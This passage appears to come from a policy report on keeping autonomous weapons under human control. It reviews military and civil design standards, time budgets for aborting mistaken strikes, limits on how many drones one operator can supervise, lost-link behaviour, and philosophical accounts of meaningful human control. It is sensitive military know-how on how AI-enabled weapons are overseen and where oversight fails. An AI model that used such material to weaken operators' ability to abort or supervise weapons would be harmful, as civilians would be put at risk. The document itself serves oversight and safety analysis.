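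Another clause forbids making users do mental arithmetic. An operator deciding whether to call off a missile should therefore see the seconds left before impact, rather than having to work them out from range and speed.

Designers protect critical controls against accidental use with physical guards and extra steps. The Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1992), an older edition of MIL-STD-1472, required a cover over any push button that must not be pressed by accident, and the open cover could not obstruct the button. The current edition requires users to acknowledge any on-screen entry with irreversible or potentially destructive consequences before the system carries it out.

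Some clauses that suit office software could make a weapon harder to control. One requires users to confirm an abort that would erase data entries or changes. This protects someone filling in a long form, but a designer who applied it to a weapon's abort command would add a step when seconds matter. Another clause lets users accept a default value with a single keystroke. If the software offers "hostile" as the default label for a vehicle, agreeing is the quickest action. A weapon standard should probably require more deliberate steps to fire than to abort.

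The audit also shows that a buyer can learn little from a general claim of compliance. Astro UXDS rated its kit compliant with many clauses on menus, labels and messages. It marked the clauses that matter most for stopping a weapon as not applicable, namely those on maximum response times and on the user's ability to stop a control process at any point. This is reasonable for a supplier of screen components, which often has to leave such things to the application's developer.

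MIL-STD-1472H requires the system to make its operating mode and availability accessible to users. An older civil aviation standard, the FAA's *Automation*, also recommends keeping the user informed of what the automation intends to do and providing a manual override, and it prohibits removing the user from the command role. Displaying intent would be especially useful on an autonomous weapon, because the operator needs to know which vehicle it will attack next while there is still time to object.

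### Designing around the operator's task

MIL-STD-46855 covers an earlier stage of design, when the operator's job is defined, because a legible screen doesn't help an operator whose job is impossible. It is a process standard, so it prescribes the work a contractor must do and leaves most features of the product to MIL-STD-1472. The current version, Revision A, dates from May 2011, and the Department of Defense revalidated it in 2016 and December 2020, according to the listing for *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011).

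Engineers start with what the system has to achieve, without assuming how much of the work people will do. They estimate how accurately and quickly people and machines could perform each function, then allocate it to hardware, software or a person. They then break each person's functions into tasks. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* requires them to compare the time each task takes with the time the operator has, and to check whether any tasks must be done at the same time.

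Critical tasks get a closer analysis, with a list of 23 items. For the task of aborting an attack, the engineers would set down:

- the information an operator needs to recognise a wrong target, and the information the display actually gives;
- the decisions the operator could reach, and the actions that would follow from each;
- the time available;
- the feedback that tells the operator whether the abort worked;
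- the likelihood and severity of a mistake, and the chance of recovering from it;
- whatever else the operator has to do at that moment.

Suppose this analysis found that an operator needed twelve seconds to recognise the mistake and press the button, but had only eight. Engineers would learn before building anything that they had to slow the attack, improve the display or move the decision earlier. Finding such problems early is perhaps the process standard's most useful contribution to controllability, because a larger font or a better button can't make up the four-second shortfall.

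The standard then calls for tests with people who resemble the intended users in skill, experience and size, wearing the clothing they would wear on the job. They must perform normal, emergency and degraded-mode tasks. After a failure, reviewers must determine whether the cause was faulty equipment, a mismatch between people and the system, or human error. For human errors in critical tasks, they must also find out why the error occurred, including any design feature that contributed.

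MIL-STD-46855A requires the test plan to define acceptable performance instead of setting a threshold itself. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855* says that the latitude it gives contractors is intentional. A buyer can also leave the standard out of the contract or ignore good practice altogether, as happened with the touch-screen steering of an American destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017.

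Training is less well covered. Stohr and Merriman (2024) surveyed the American standards for fitting people and systems together in *SAE International G-45 HSI Committee Process Standards at HSI and Domain Levels*. They found process standards for human factors, safety, staffing and living conditions, but none for training. That is a significant gap if, as the specialists interviewed by Puscas argued, a good interface can't replace a sound mental model of the weapon. The G-45 committee had only recently set up a group to see whether the Pentagon would benefit from a training standard. It also planned to help revise MIL-STD-46855A and MIL-STD-1472H.

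Britain has a comparable process standard, Defence Standard 00-251, under which suppliers plan human factors work and provide evidence that they have done it. Like the American standard, it governs the design process and doesn't specify how quickly an operator must be able to stop a particular weapon.

The Pentagon recently adopted ANSI/HFES 400, a 2021 standard from the American Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, to measure progress through this work. The standard defines nine human readiness levels to match the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. At levels 1 to 3, researchers study the people involved and set requirements. At levels 4 to 6, they test concepts and prototypes, mostly in simulation. Levels 7 and 8 require trials of the system with representative users. Level 9 means successful use in operations, with continued monitoring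 of how people and the system perform together. USD(R&E)'s *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) quotes a Pentagon official as saying the department previously had no way to quantify this kind of maturity.

The two scales are most informative together. A drone at technology level 8 and human level 4 flies and hits its targets, but nobody has tried the finished system with ordinary crews. A contract could forbid production until the human level reached 7 or 8. But the level measures how far testing has gone, so a buyer would still have to specify what crews must be able to do in the tests.

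### Ranking software by the control it has

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, specifies how thoroughly engineers should check software that could contribute to an accident. The current version, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds a first set of changes to the 2012 edition. A working group is responsible for reviewing and updating the standard. Its 2024 slides are in the archive of the NDIA, the American defence industry's association.

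Engineers can often estimate how frequently a valve or a battery will fail, but the standard rejects this approach for software. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's reasoning that nobody can estimate the reliability of software in the same way as the reliability of hardware. Engineers therefore look at how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. Some analysts go further and set the probability of a software failure to 1 when calculating the risk of an accident, according to slides in the NDIA archive.

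Other NDIA slides describe the procedure, which starts with a hazard the safety team has identified. Engineers place the software in one of five control categories, then combine the category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the minimum checking the software must undergo.

| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
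|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: something or someone else must complete the command, with independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs a person's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

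At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the detailed design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. If a contractor skips the required tasks, the index determines the hazard's risk level, and a senior official must decide whether to accept that risk.

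In MIL-STD-882E, "semi-autonomous" describes software that acts by itself but leaves time for intervention. This is closer to an operator-supervised weapon than to what weapons policy calls semi-autonomous.

If a program that classifies vehicles in drone video could label a bus as a rocket launcher, the hazard is an attack on the bus. Its severity is catastrophic, because one death is enough for that rating.

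An army first uses the program for advice. The label appears beside the video, and an officer who also has radar data and reports from scouts decides whether to attack. If the label is one input among several, the program is in category 4 and gets index 3. If the officer depends on the label, but independent checks would catch an error, the program is in category 3 and gets index 2.

The army then connects the same program to the weapon, so that the label "rocket launcher" starts an attack. If nobody can intervene, the program is in category 1 and gets index 1. Its code and error rate haven't changed, but engineers now have to analyse the detailed design and the code as well.

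Adding a supervisor who has time to stop the attack moves the program to category 2, but the index stays at 1, so where people could die, a manufacturer can't use the supervisor as a reason to check the software less. This seems a good rule for weapons, since the amount of checking doesn't depend on how alert the supervisor is.

The lower ranking for advice, by contrast, depends heavily on the officer checking the program's labels. If the officer simply approved every label, the ranking would be too low. Boardman and McNeish discuss this problem as "nominal human control" in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The engineers could still have put the program in category 4, because they judge the design on paper. A weapon standard could close this gap by letting a manufacturer claim the lower category only after trials in which officers catch wrong labels.

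The ranking also depends on which hazards the safety team lists. A team that considered only explosions on the launcher would never rank the classifier for the risk of an attack on a bus. A minimum standard could require the hazard list for every weapon that uses such software to include an attack on the wrong target.

### States and handovers

ISO/IEC TS 8200 sets out what an AI system needs to be controllable, whereas MIL-STD-882E classifies software by its authority. The first edition, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard. It covers AI in general, including systems that government agencies develop or use.

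The specification requires a controllable system to represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions to change state. For example, a drone might have the states "searching", "tracking", "attacking" and "returning". The operator must be able to tell which state it is in, and an abort command must take it from "attacking" to "returning".

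ISO classifies a system's states by whether they are safe and, separately, by whether the system is working as specified. A drone that fails to attack anything may be broken but safe. If a drone attacks a bus because its target profile covers buses, it is working as specified but is unsafe. ISO treats uncertain states as unsafe, a cautious rule that would be worth copying for weapons.

The definition of an "out of control state" is harder to apply to weapons. It covers any unsafe state in which the system can't receive or execute control instructions, and it lists interrupted communications as one cause. A drone that keeps attacking after its radio link fails would seem to fit, even if it stays within the area and time its commander set. The American directive allows that drone to continue. Most missiles that guide themselves after launch would fit the definition too, so a weapon standard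 couldn't simply prohibit every out of control state. It could require designers to identify every period in which a weapon can't be recalled, state the longest each can last, and make the interface show the operator when one is about to begin.

ISO also says that when a change of state fails, the system can go back to its original state, then retry or stay there. That is sensible for a credit-scoring program, but a weapon that failed to move from "attacking" to "returning" could go back to attacking. A weapon standard would have to specify a safe fallback instead, such as climbing away from the target or disarming the warhead.

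In a transfer of control, one controller releases the system's control points, such as switches and command channels, and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. Suppose a ship's crew hands a drone to troops ashore. If the crew releases it too early, nobody can stop it until the troops take over, and if both groups keep control, they could send contradictory orders. ISO recommends designing handovers to reduce such uncertainty and keeping them within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity, but its introduction gives no figures for those limits.

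NATO's STANAG 4586 standard gives allied drones and control stations a common set of messages. Its levels of interoperability range from receiving a drone's sensor data to full control, including launch and landing. Common messages let a second crew take over a drone, but they can't ensure that the crew knows what the drone was doing just before the handover.

The needs of human controllers go beyond ISO's two conditions. Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, set out six dimensions of control developed by a NATO research team:

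- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action;
- the ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or through limits set beforehand;
- time to decide and act;
- understanding of the situation;
- understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict what it will do.

The team treats all six NATO dimensions as matters of degree. ISO's conditions mostly concern the second and fifth, because the specification describes functions of the machine and leaves open whether a person or another piece of software controls it. A weapon might therefore be controllable in ISO's sense even if only another program could stop it. ISO describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a weapon standard that borrowed its framework would have to add that the controller is a person. The NATO dimensions would be a reasonable checklist of what that person needs, but they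 have no thresholds.

### A number for controllability

The car industry quantifies controllability. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), its standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, grades each hazard by the share of drivers or other road users who could be expected to avoid harm.

| Class | Description | Share expected to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | In effect, everyone |
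| C1 | Simply controllable | 99 per cent or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 to 99 per cent |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 per cent |

Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often drivers are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The result is a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level. For example, if a steering fault could kill someone in a common driving situation and fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could cope with it, the steering must meet level D. If at least 90 per cent could cope, the level falls to C, and if at least 99 per cent could, it falls to B.

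Weapon standards lack something close to this. A clause could require that at least 99 per cent of trained crews stop an attack on a protected vehicle in time. That would give "timely deactivation" a meaning that testers could check, although proving a share that high takes hundreds of trials. The vehicle industry has attracted attention for this reason before, and Puscas also draws lessons about controllability from it.

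The analogy works best for trained crews. ISO 26262 has to cover average drivers, including tired and inexperienced ones, whereas an army selects its operators and can drill them on a specific failure. A weapon standard could therefore set a higher share. But the figure would hold only for crews with that training, and the army would have to measure it again if it shortened the course or gave each operator more drones.

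Hostile interference is a bigger problem. Unlike a burst tyre, an enemy can choose the moment when the operator is least able to respond, for example by jamming the link just as the operator tries to abort. An enemy may also disguise a target to mislead the software. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and carmakers have separate standards for cyberattacks (ISO/SAE 21434) and for systems that work as built but misjudge their surroundings (ISO 21448). The classifier that mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher belongs in the last category. A controllability percentage for a weapon would have to come from trials with jamming and deception, and even then it would be valid only against the tactics the testers had anticipated.

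People at risk from a missile also have less chance to avoid harm than people at risk from a car. ISO 26262 counts harm to pedestrians, and its classes allow for other road users getting out of the way. A driver usually shares the danger and can see the road. The passengers on the bus can't avoid a missile they don't know about, and the operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, watching through the same sensors that misled the software. The crew and the weapon therefore have to provide all of the control.

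The classes in ISO 26262, the car standard, reduce the rigour required of the machine when a driver is able to cope. MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard, allows no such reduction for a supervisor when people could die. For weapons, the American rule looks safer. A percentage of successful interventions could be an additional requirement, but meeting it shouldn't allow manufacturers to test the software less.

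### What carries over to systems that learn

Engineers wrote most of these requirements for software whose behaviour stays the same between tests. The behaviour of a frozen machine-learning model, one whose training has ended, is fixed, but nobody can read it from the program's code. A model that keeps learning in the field can also change after approval.

| Requirement | Frozen model | Model that keeps learning |
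|---|---|---|
| Legible displays, alerts, guarded switches | Carries over | Carries over |
| Ranking software by control and severity | Carries over | Carries over |
| Analysis of the code | Finds errors in the program around the model, but few in what it has learned | Same limit |
| A complete list of system states | May never be complete | May never be complete, and can become outdated |
| User trials, readiness levels and controllability percentages | Valid for the version and conditions tested | Can lapse when the behaviour changes |

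The requirements in the first two rows apply however engineers produced the software, because they concern what the operator sees and touches or what the software is authorized to do. For example, an abort switch must work whether it interrupts a hand-written rule or a neural network.

Code analysis is the main weakness in applying MIL-STD-882E to learned software. The strictest index requires it, but a reviewer can find the code faultless even if the system mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher, because that error comes from numerical weights adjusted in training. Much of the assurance would have to come from checks on the training data and tests on unfamiliar scenes instead. ISO acknowledges in TS 8200 that, because nobody can determine all of a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, the system may always have states that its designers haven't identified. An independent mechanism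 that can stop the weapon whatever the model produces is therefore more useful than a long list of anticipated states.

Trials are the larger difficulty for a model that keeps learning. Operators learn what a weapon tends to do, and they may become less able to predict it as it changes. Puscas concludes that such systems need additional training methods to keep operators' mental models and trust in line with the machine. ISO has separate requirements for continuous learning systems and a procedure for validating a system retrospectively. Neither would help people attacked between a harmful change and its discovery. The simplest design rule is to prevent the weapon from learning during use and to treat each new model as a changed product, whose crews must repeat the trials of critical tasks before it returns to service.

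## How much time and information an operator needs to keep control

An abort button helps only if the operator can use it before the weapon strikes. MIL-STD-46855A requires engineers to check whether the operator can do so but sets no threshold for passing. Analysts can calculate a threshold before anyone builds the weapon, starting from the moment it becomes too late to stop an attack.

### The time budget

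Stopping a mistaken attack takes six steps. The operator notices a sign of the error, understands it, decides to intervene and presses the stop button. The system then transmits the command, and the weapon breaks off. All six must happen between the first visible sign of the error and the last moment when the crew can still prevent or abort the engagement.

*T*<sub>need</sub> = notice + understand + decide + act + transmit + take effect

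*T*<sub>available</sub> = last stopping point − first visible sign

Both times vary. Operators are slower at the end of a long watch, and jamming delays the command. A requirement should therefore state a probability:

P(*T*<sub>need</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>available</sub>) ≥ *p*

Here *p* is the share of mistaken attacks that crews must be able to stop, such as 0.95.

Suppose an air-defence battery in automatic mode has labelled an airliner as hostile. The altitude reading first contradicts the label 20 seconds before the crew's last chance to stop the engagement. Crews take 15 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. (These figures are illustrative.) If response times follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds fall between 11 and 19 seconds. The 20-second limit is (20 − 15) / 4 = 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so crews respond in time in about 89 per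 cent of cases.

To reach 95 per cent, the average would have to fall to 20 − (1.645 × 4), or about 13.4 seconds. Designers could get the same result by making the error visible 1.6 seconds earlier, and trainers could do so by making crews consistent enough to cut the standard deviation from 4 seconds to about 3. Reaching 99 per cent through speed alone would require an average of about 10.7 seconds.

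The normal distribution is probably too optimistic, because some operators take minutes to notice a problem and some never do. If they overlook the altitude reading in one case in 20, success falls from 89 to 85 per cent, and greater speed could not raise it above 95 per cent. Analysts should estimate the chance of a missed sign separately, which requires trials with real crews.

### Information that starts the clock

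The available time begins with the first visible sign of an error, so it depends on the display as well as the weapon's speed. If the altitude reading is on a page the crew rarely opens, most of the 20 seconds may pass before anyone sees it. If the display shows only the label "hostile" and a confidence score, an error produces no visible sign, and the available time is zero however slowly the weapon moves. A standard could require designers to list each kind of targeting error, the independent evidence that would reveal it, and when that evidence reaches the screen.

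Operators take longer to decide when a wrong abort could do serious harm. If the "airliner" is really a missile, calling off the interceptor could mean losing the ship. A reversible command might help. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends controls that let people start an intervention quickly and sometimes revise it afterwards. An operator who suspects a target is mislabeled, but isn't sure, could press a "hold" button to make a circling drone wait while they check, though the button would do little for an interceptor already in flight.

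Control can also be scored on a scale. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates a state's control over a cyber weapon on five dimensions, including the time between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible. This dimension scores 0 if the two happen together and 1 if they are hours apart. If a minimum standard combined the dimensions into a weighted total, good record-keeping could make up for having no way to abort. The weights are also uncertain, because the paper found no published study that had asked people to weigh these dimensions against each other. Measuring control as the probability of stopping the attack avoids both problems.

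### Two alerts at once

The air-defence calculation assumes a single alert and an operator with nothing else to do. If the battery mislabels two airliners at the same moment and one operator deals with them in turn, the first still takes 15 seconds on average. The second has to wait, so it takes an average of 30 seconds from the alert. Only 20 seconds are available, and the chance of stopping the attack on the second airliner in time is about 4 per cent.

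The actual time would be slightly shorter, because the operator can turn to the second alert while the first command is still on its way. But if transmission and the weapon's response take three of the 15 seconds, the second abort takes effect after 27 seconds, which is still too late. Even the improved crew that averages 13.4 seconds would miss the deadline.

A single command that halts every engagement would let the operator make one decision instead of two. The army could also add a second operator. Software that held fire until someone answered each alert would protect the airliners, but it would be dangerous if a supposed airliner turned out to be a missile.

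Average workload hides this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects such as test tubes, estimates how busy one person would be looking after several of them:

*ρ* = *N* × *T*<sub>int</sub> / *T*<sub>auto</sub>

Here *N* is the number of robots, *T*<sub>int</sub> the attention each one needs during a run and *T*<sub>auto</sub> the length of the run. For ten robots, the person would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long they might wait. At 30.8 per cent, if alerts came at random, roughly three in ten would arrive while the person was already busy. Unlike a laboratory robot holding a test tube, a missile can't pause until someone is free.

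### How many vehicles one person can manage

Armies that want one operator to run many drones can use an estimate called fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic equation:

*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

*NT* (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below a set level. *IT* (interaction time) is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. If a drone can operate alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. While the operator attends to one drone, the other four operate on their own.

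Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used a close variant to plan a simulated building inspection. They estimated that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.81 seconds on average, which gave a fan-out of about 10.6. Half of the interactions were five-second checks at take-off, but rerouting a drone took 51 seconds and flying one by hand after a fault took 38. If one drone needed rerouting while another needed to be flown by hand, the operator would be occupied for about a minute and a half.

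Six experienced pilots then tried the system. Their scores for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten, which was roughly the number the equation had recommended. Each drone still inspected almost as much, so a buyer who measured only the inspection work would have missed the loss of awareness. The test was a civil simulation with six pilots, so it can't establish how many weapons one soldier should supervise.

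Some of the equation's weaknesses have been known for two decades. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested an early version on simulated search robots. They first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or stopped making progress. The results were much too high, because real users stepped in earlier when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. Olsen and Wood also reasoned that interaction time should rise with the number of robots, since the operator spends longer working out which one needs help and remembering what it was doing.

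Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

A 30-second wait reduces the fan-out in the earlier example from five to three. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, using one of four levels of automation. Including the waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. The fall was smallest at the highest level of automation, where the software armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

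Each level had only three people, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages are rough. Their direction is more certain, because adding a wait to the equation can only lower the result. A normal distribution is a poor fit for the waits. Those caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds with a standard deviation of 240, so a normal distribution would make about one in seven of them negative.

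For weapons, the main problem is that neglect time is defined as ending when a vehicle's performance drops, and a drone attacking the wrong lorry may seem to be performing well. A safer definition would be the longest time an operator can look away and still stop any attack the weapon might begin. If an operator has 20 seconds to stop an attack and needs 15, neglect time is 5 seconds. The fan-out is then 5 / 15 + 1, or about 1.3, so each operator can control only one weapon.

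Group commands can let one operator control more robots for some tasks. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military robot swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots, and notes that sending one command to many robots reduces the time spent on each. This works for changing a route or ordering every drone to stop, but it doesn't reduce the number of targets someone has to judge. If ten drones find ten vehicles, the operator still has ten decisions to make. A standard should therefore limit the number of weapons per operator according to how many engagement decisions could arise at once.

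### When the weapon is out of contact

An abort command also needs a working link. If the link works nine times out of ten when needed, a crew that would otherwise stop 95 per cent of mistaken attacks stops only about 86 per cent, because it can't stop any during an outage. Designers can't assume that better radios will solve this soon. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) treats the timely exchange of information between sensors, AI and operators under enemy interference as an unsolved engineering problem, and calls for trials of jamming-resistant connections in 2026 and 2027.

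*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* gives half marks for an abort that relies on a link that may be unavailable. This scoring seems too coarse for a buyer, because a link that drops for one second an hour would score the same as one that is down for most of the flight.

While the link is down, people control the weapon only through decisions they made before launch. They set its operating limits, and they or its designers chose its lost-link behaviour. Analysts can estimate the effect of the limits:

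expected wrong engagements = area × civilian lookalikes per unit of area × false-match rate

Suppose a drone searches 10 square kilometres for rocket launchers to attack. Each square kilometre contains on average 0.5 civilian vehicles that resemble a launcher, and the software mistakes 2 per cent of these vehicles for launchers. The expected number of wrong engagements per mission is 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Halving the search area reduces this to 0.05. An army that flew 100 missions over the full area should expect about ten wrong engagements, which may be a more useful number for the officer who must approve the limits.

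A standard should require designers to state the assumptions behind the estimate. The estimate counts each lookalike once, but a drone that circles for an hour may see the same lorry many times and could misidentify it on each pass, which is one reason to limit duration as well as area. Halving the area may also achieve little if the remaining half contains the only village. The figures also go out of date, because a road that was empty at launch can fill with refugees. Limiting the time since last contact would address this more directly than limiting total flying time.

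The designer also has to choose what the weapon does when the link fails.

| Response | Effect on control | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: break off, then hold position, land or disarm | Prevents attacks that nobody can call off | The enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer, and may shoot it down or capture it |
| Return to a set area | Prevents the same attacks, and may restore contact | The mission fails, the route back may reveal the launch site, and a one-way drone may lack the fuel |
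| Continue the mission | Leaves operating limits as the only control | The mission can still succeed, but the commander can't cancel it if plans change or friendly troops move in |

A weapon can combine these responses. It could keep flying and searching but start no new attack until contact returns, or it could finish an attack only on a target the operator had already selected. The American directive had a similar requirement for semi-autonomous drones until 2023. Designers also have to decide how long the weapon should wait after losing contact before it responds. A drone would be useless if it turned back after every half-second dropout, but if it waited a minute, it could attack something in the meantime.

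Holding fire seems the right default when a weapon searching among civilians loses contact with its operator, even though this gives the enemy a reason to jam the link. Letting the weapon continue is easier to defend in an empty stretch of sea. A standard could allow a weapon to continue only where the expected number of wrong engagements, for the area and time remaining, is below a limit that a named authority has set in advance.

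### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a philosophical account on which a weapon could be under human control even if nobody can reach it. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see a good reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside, so their behaviour doesn't respond to the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people acting through machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

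**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and, if their presence gave its users a reason to call off the attack, change its behaviour. Good results alone don't prove tracking, because the system might fail to respond correctly in different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

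**Tracing** means that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates the condition to require that this person have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. A drunk driver can't control the car properly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander may be responsible for what a weapon does after losing contact with it, provided they understood before launch what it might do. If the manufacturer concealed a fault, the manufacturer may be responsible instead.

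Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon continuously, and the reasons the weapon tracks can be those of a designer or lawmaker. But the tracking condition is hard to satisfy in a land battle. When soldiers surrender, people have a decisive reason to stop attacking them, but a weapon that identifies targets only by heat and shape would keep attacking. Keeping such a weapon away from places where people might surrender would make this failure less likely, but the weapon still couldn't respond to a surrender.

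Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four design properties. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties carry over to weapons fairly directly:

- **A bounded domain.** Designers define where the system can operate and where it morally ought to, and build in constraints such as a geofence. For a weapon, these are the operating limits.
- **Compatible representations.** People and machine need matching pictures of the task and of who is in control. A driver and an automated car are in danger if each treats the other as being in charge. A drone and its operator have the same problem after a failed handover.
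- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver with the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid the crash.
- **Links between machine actions and human decisions.** People know they are responsible when they make a decision, and investigators can later identify the decisions behind an outcome. A weapon would need records of who set each limit and what they knew at the time.

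The third property gives a moral reason for the time budget. An officer who has 10 seconds for a task that takes 15 has the authority to do it but not the ability, so it would be unfair to blame that officer for the result.

The properties are a good reason to include such clauses, but they are weak evidence that the clauses work, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived them from discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, not from trials. The researchers regard moral boundaries as the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and nobody can fully quantify them. For example, a geofence can keep a drone out of a town, but no comparable device can determine whether an attack is proportionate.

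### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong goal. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating advanced machines more like subordinates under mission command, which many Western armies practise. The commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct human control gives up the speed that makes AI useful and depends on links an enemy can disrupt. They say delegating decisions within the commander's intent would avoid both problems while keeping the commander accountable.

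The proposal's fictional example is a ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, but the message fails, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

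This seems a sensible result for an ambulance, because the soldier needs surgery and waiting by the tree would defeat the purpose of the order. It would be a bad precedent for a weapon. A drone might have permission to attack within 10 square kilometres, lose contact, and then detect a launcher one kilometre outside the boundary. Attacking might serve the commander's wider intent, but the commander may have drawn the boundary because of a refugee camp that isn't in the drone's data, and approval afterwards can't undo the strike.

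Hepworth and colleagues call for certified, bounded behaviour, so their proposal could include limits that stay fixed when the link fails. A standard could separate preferences from limits. The machine might be free to trade speed against concealment, but only a new human order could extend its area, duration, target types or number of engagements. S. K. Devitt, whose earlier work they cite, suggested a similar idea called advance control directives. These would set out beforehand what a weapon may do in a range of situations, and are modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

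The criticism of control also addresses a narrow version of it, because Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Tracking and tracing require neither continuous oversight nor a permanent link, and a commander who sets firm limits and understands the weapon could satisfy both conditions. The remaining dispute is over how far a machine may reinterpret its orders when nobody can answer it. A human subordinate who reinterprets orders can recognise a surrender and face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines.

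### The argument from speed

The need for speed is the strongest reason for letting weapons act without approval. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, detected three kilometres from a ship, reaches it in ten seconds. If an operator takes 15 seconds on average to approve a shot, with a standard deviation of 4, approval comes in time in only about 11 per cent of cases. Requiring approval would therefore leave the ship undefended most of the time. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a later paper on the tracking account, notes that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective control over a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

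In missile defence the attacker sets the pace, but when a drone hunts for vehicles, the commander mostly does, so the drone may not need the same freedom to act without a human check. A 15-second check would take less than half of one per cent of an hour-long search. A lorry moving at 54 kilometres an hour covers 225 metres in that time, but the drone can often follow it. Some targets will reach cover during the check and some communication links will fail, but commanders can weigh this military disadvantage against the risk to civilians.

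Limits and control can therefore differ by type of use. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose a scale based on risk. AI could handle routine tasks alone and would need supervision for moderate-risk ones. People would make the final decision in high-risk operations, such as deploying autonomous weapons. If that meant a person had to decide on each shot, the scale would rule out automatic missile defence. A standard for weapons would also have to consider how much time the operator has and what the weapon attacks.

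| Use | Who sets the pace | Main means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors against incoming missiles | The attacker | Narrow target profile, protected sectors for airliners, a time limit on automatic mode, switch-off between salvos |
| Drone searching for vehicles, with a link | Mostly the commander | Approval or abort of each engagement within the time budget |
| The same drone without a link | The commander, until contact fails | Fixed operating limits, and no new attacks unless expected errors are below the ceiling |

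A weapon capable of several uses would have to meet the requirements for each. The standard would also have to stop designers from creating avoidable time pressure. For example, a drone that dives within three seconds of detecting a vehicle leaves no time for an abort only because of how it was designed. Before relying on operating limits alone, the developer should have to show that the threat causes the shortage of time and that a slower attack or an earlier alert wouldn't solve the problem.

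## What experiments show about operators and interface design

The time budget is useful only if operators act on the signs of error on their display. Researchers test this by giving people a task and an automated aid, making the aid fail on purpose, and counting how many failures people catch.

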